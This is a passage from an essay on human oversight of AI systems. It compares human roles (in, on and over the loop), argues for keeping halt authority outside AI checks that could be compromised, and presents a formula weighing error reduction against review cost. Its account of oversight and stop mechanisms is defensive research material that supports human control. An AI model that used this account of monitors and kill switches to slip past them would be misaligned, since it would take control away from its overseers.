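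The accountability argument supports having a human reviewer, but mainly for decisions that someone contests, and only if the reviewer can change the outcome. Responsibility for the system as a whole should stay with the organization that built or deployed it. The argument is much weaker for decisions that aren't about people. Crootof and colleagues give the example of predicting which sewers need maintenance, and much of the code that AI agents write is similar.

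### Authority without checking every output

People can control what a system is for without checking everything it does. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes a human *in* the loop from a human *on* the loop, who monitors the system and steps in when something unusual happens. A human *over* the loop sets the objectives and reviews overall performance. This role doesn't require outperforming the AI on individual cases, just as a business owner can set the company's goals without being its best accountant.

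*Builder, Defender, Breaker* gives a technical reason for keeping this authority in human hands. A program can pass every test and still do the wrong thing if its specification, the description of what it should do, is mistaken. More AI checkers won't help if they all test the program against the same specification, so someone has to decide whether the specification is right. The power to halt the system must also be outside the AI checks, in case all of them are compromised.

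Knowing when to use that power is difficult. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that testing before deployment can't cover everything an agent might do, and that reviewing its outputs misses errors too. It concludes that people have to supervise agents while they run. If so, setting objectives and reading a monthly summary won't be enough. A person who can stop an agent but never notices a reason to stop it provides no protection, so accuracy still matters.

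How accurately people judge an AI's actions matters less for limits they set in advance. If an agent has no access to a company's bank account, it can't empty the account, even if nobody is watching. A stop button, however, works only if someone presses it in time. Developers can reduce that problem with automatic triggers, for example by pausing an agent when it exceeds a spending limit and requiring a person to restart it.

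Formal authority can also mean little in practice. US aviation rules call the pilot in command "the final authority" on the operation of an aircraft, but Elish's account of Air France Flight 447 shows how badly a sudden handover from autopilot to pilots can go. In 2009, ice blocked the plane's speed sensors over the Atlantic, and the autopilot stopped working. Two of the three pilots had spent most of their flying hours in highly automated planes, monitoring the systems more than flying. Amid contradictory alarms, the crew failed to make a fairly simple correction. The plane crashed less than four and a half minutes after the sensors froze, killing all 228 people on board.

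This argument supports giving people final authority over an AI system's goals, limits and shutdown. Whoever holds that authority needs reliable information, enough time to act and regular practice in taking control.

### Is beating both members the right test?

Ferrario and colleagues argue that complementarity should not be the main test of a human-AI team. They draw on reliabilism, the theory in epistemology that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. A patient has good reason to accept a diagnosis from a doctor and an AI if that team usually gets such diagnoses right. Past complementarity is evidence that the team is reliable, but a team can be reliable without it. If an AI never made a mistake, no team could outperform it, but a doctor who always accepted its answers would also be right every time.

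They illustrate the point with a forensic laboratory that compares voices on recordings. The examiner and the software are both accurate and usually agree, so working together improves the result only slightly, while taking up the examiner's time and delaying court cases. A judge has better reasons than this small gain to trust the laboratory, such as its peer review, its regular tests of examiners' skill and its rule that staff use the software only on the kinds of recording it has been validated for.

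Ferrario and colleagues therefore subtract the cost of working together from the benefit:

net gain = Δ − λ × *c*

Here Δ is the reduction in errors compared with the better of the human and the AI, *c* is the cost, and λ is the smallest reduction in errors that an organization would accept per unit of cost. The best fact-checking system in the study by Jain and colleagues removed about 0.7 AI errors per hour of human work. That would be worthwhile for an organization whose λ is 0.5 errors per hour, but not for one whose λ is 1.

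They advise regulators not to require complementarity, because organizations would then aim for a relative score and could neglect the reliability of the whole process. They prefer monitoring, incident reports, retesting after updates, and efforts to maintain staff skills. Jain and colleagues, by contrast, call complementarity a requirement for effective human oversight under Article 14.

The right test depends on what the person is there to do. If an organization says that its reviewers catch errors, it should show that they catch enough serious ones to justify the errors they add. Good procedures and training records can't replace that evidence. The other roles need different tests:

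| Human role | Argument that supports it | What to test |
|---|---|---|
| **Standard-setter** | Values | Whether people endorse the way the AI applies their rules to new cases |
| **Auditor** | Independence | How many of the AI's own errors the person catches that other checks miss, and how many false alarms they raise |
| **Reviewer of contested decisions** | Accountability | How often appeals correct a wrong decision, and whether the reviewer has enough power, information and time |
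| **Final authority** | Control over goals, limits and shutdown | Whether people notice a problem and stop the system in time during realistic drills |

None of these tests requires people to be more accurate than the AI on average, but an organization could fail any of them. It could also fail by giving all four roles to the same person. An employee who clears a queue of AI outputs usually can't change the system's goals or take it out of service, so calling that employee the final authority would create another moral crumple zone.
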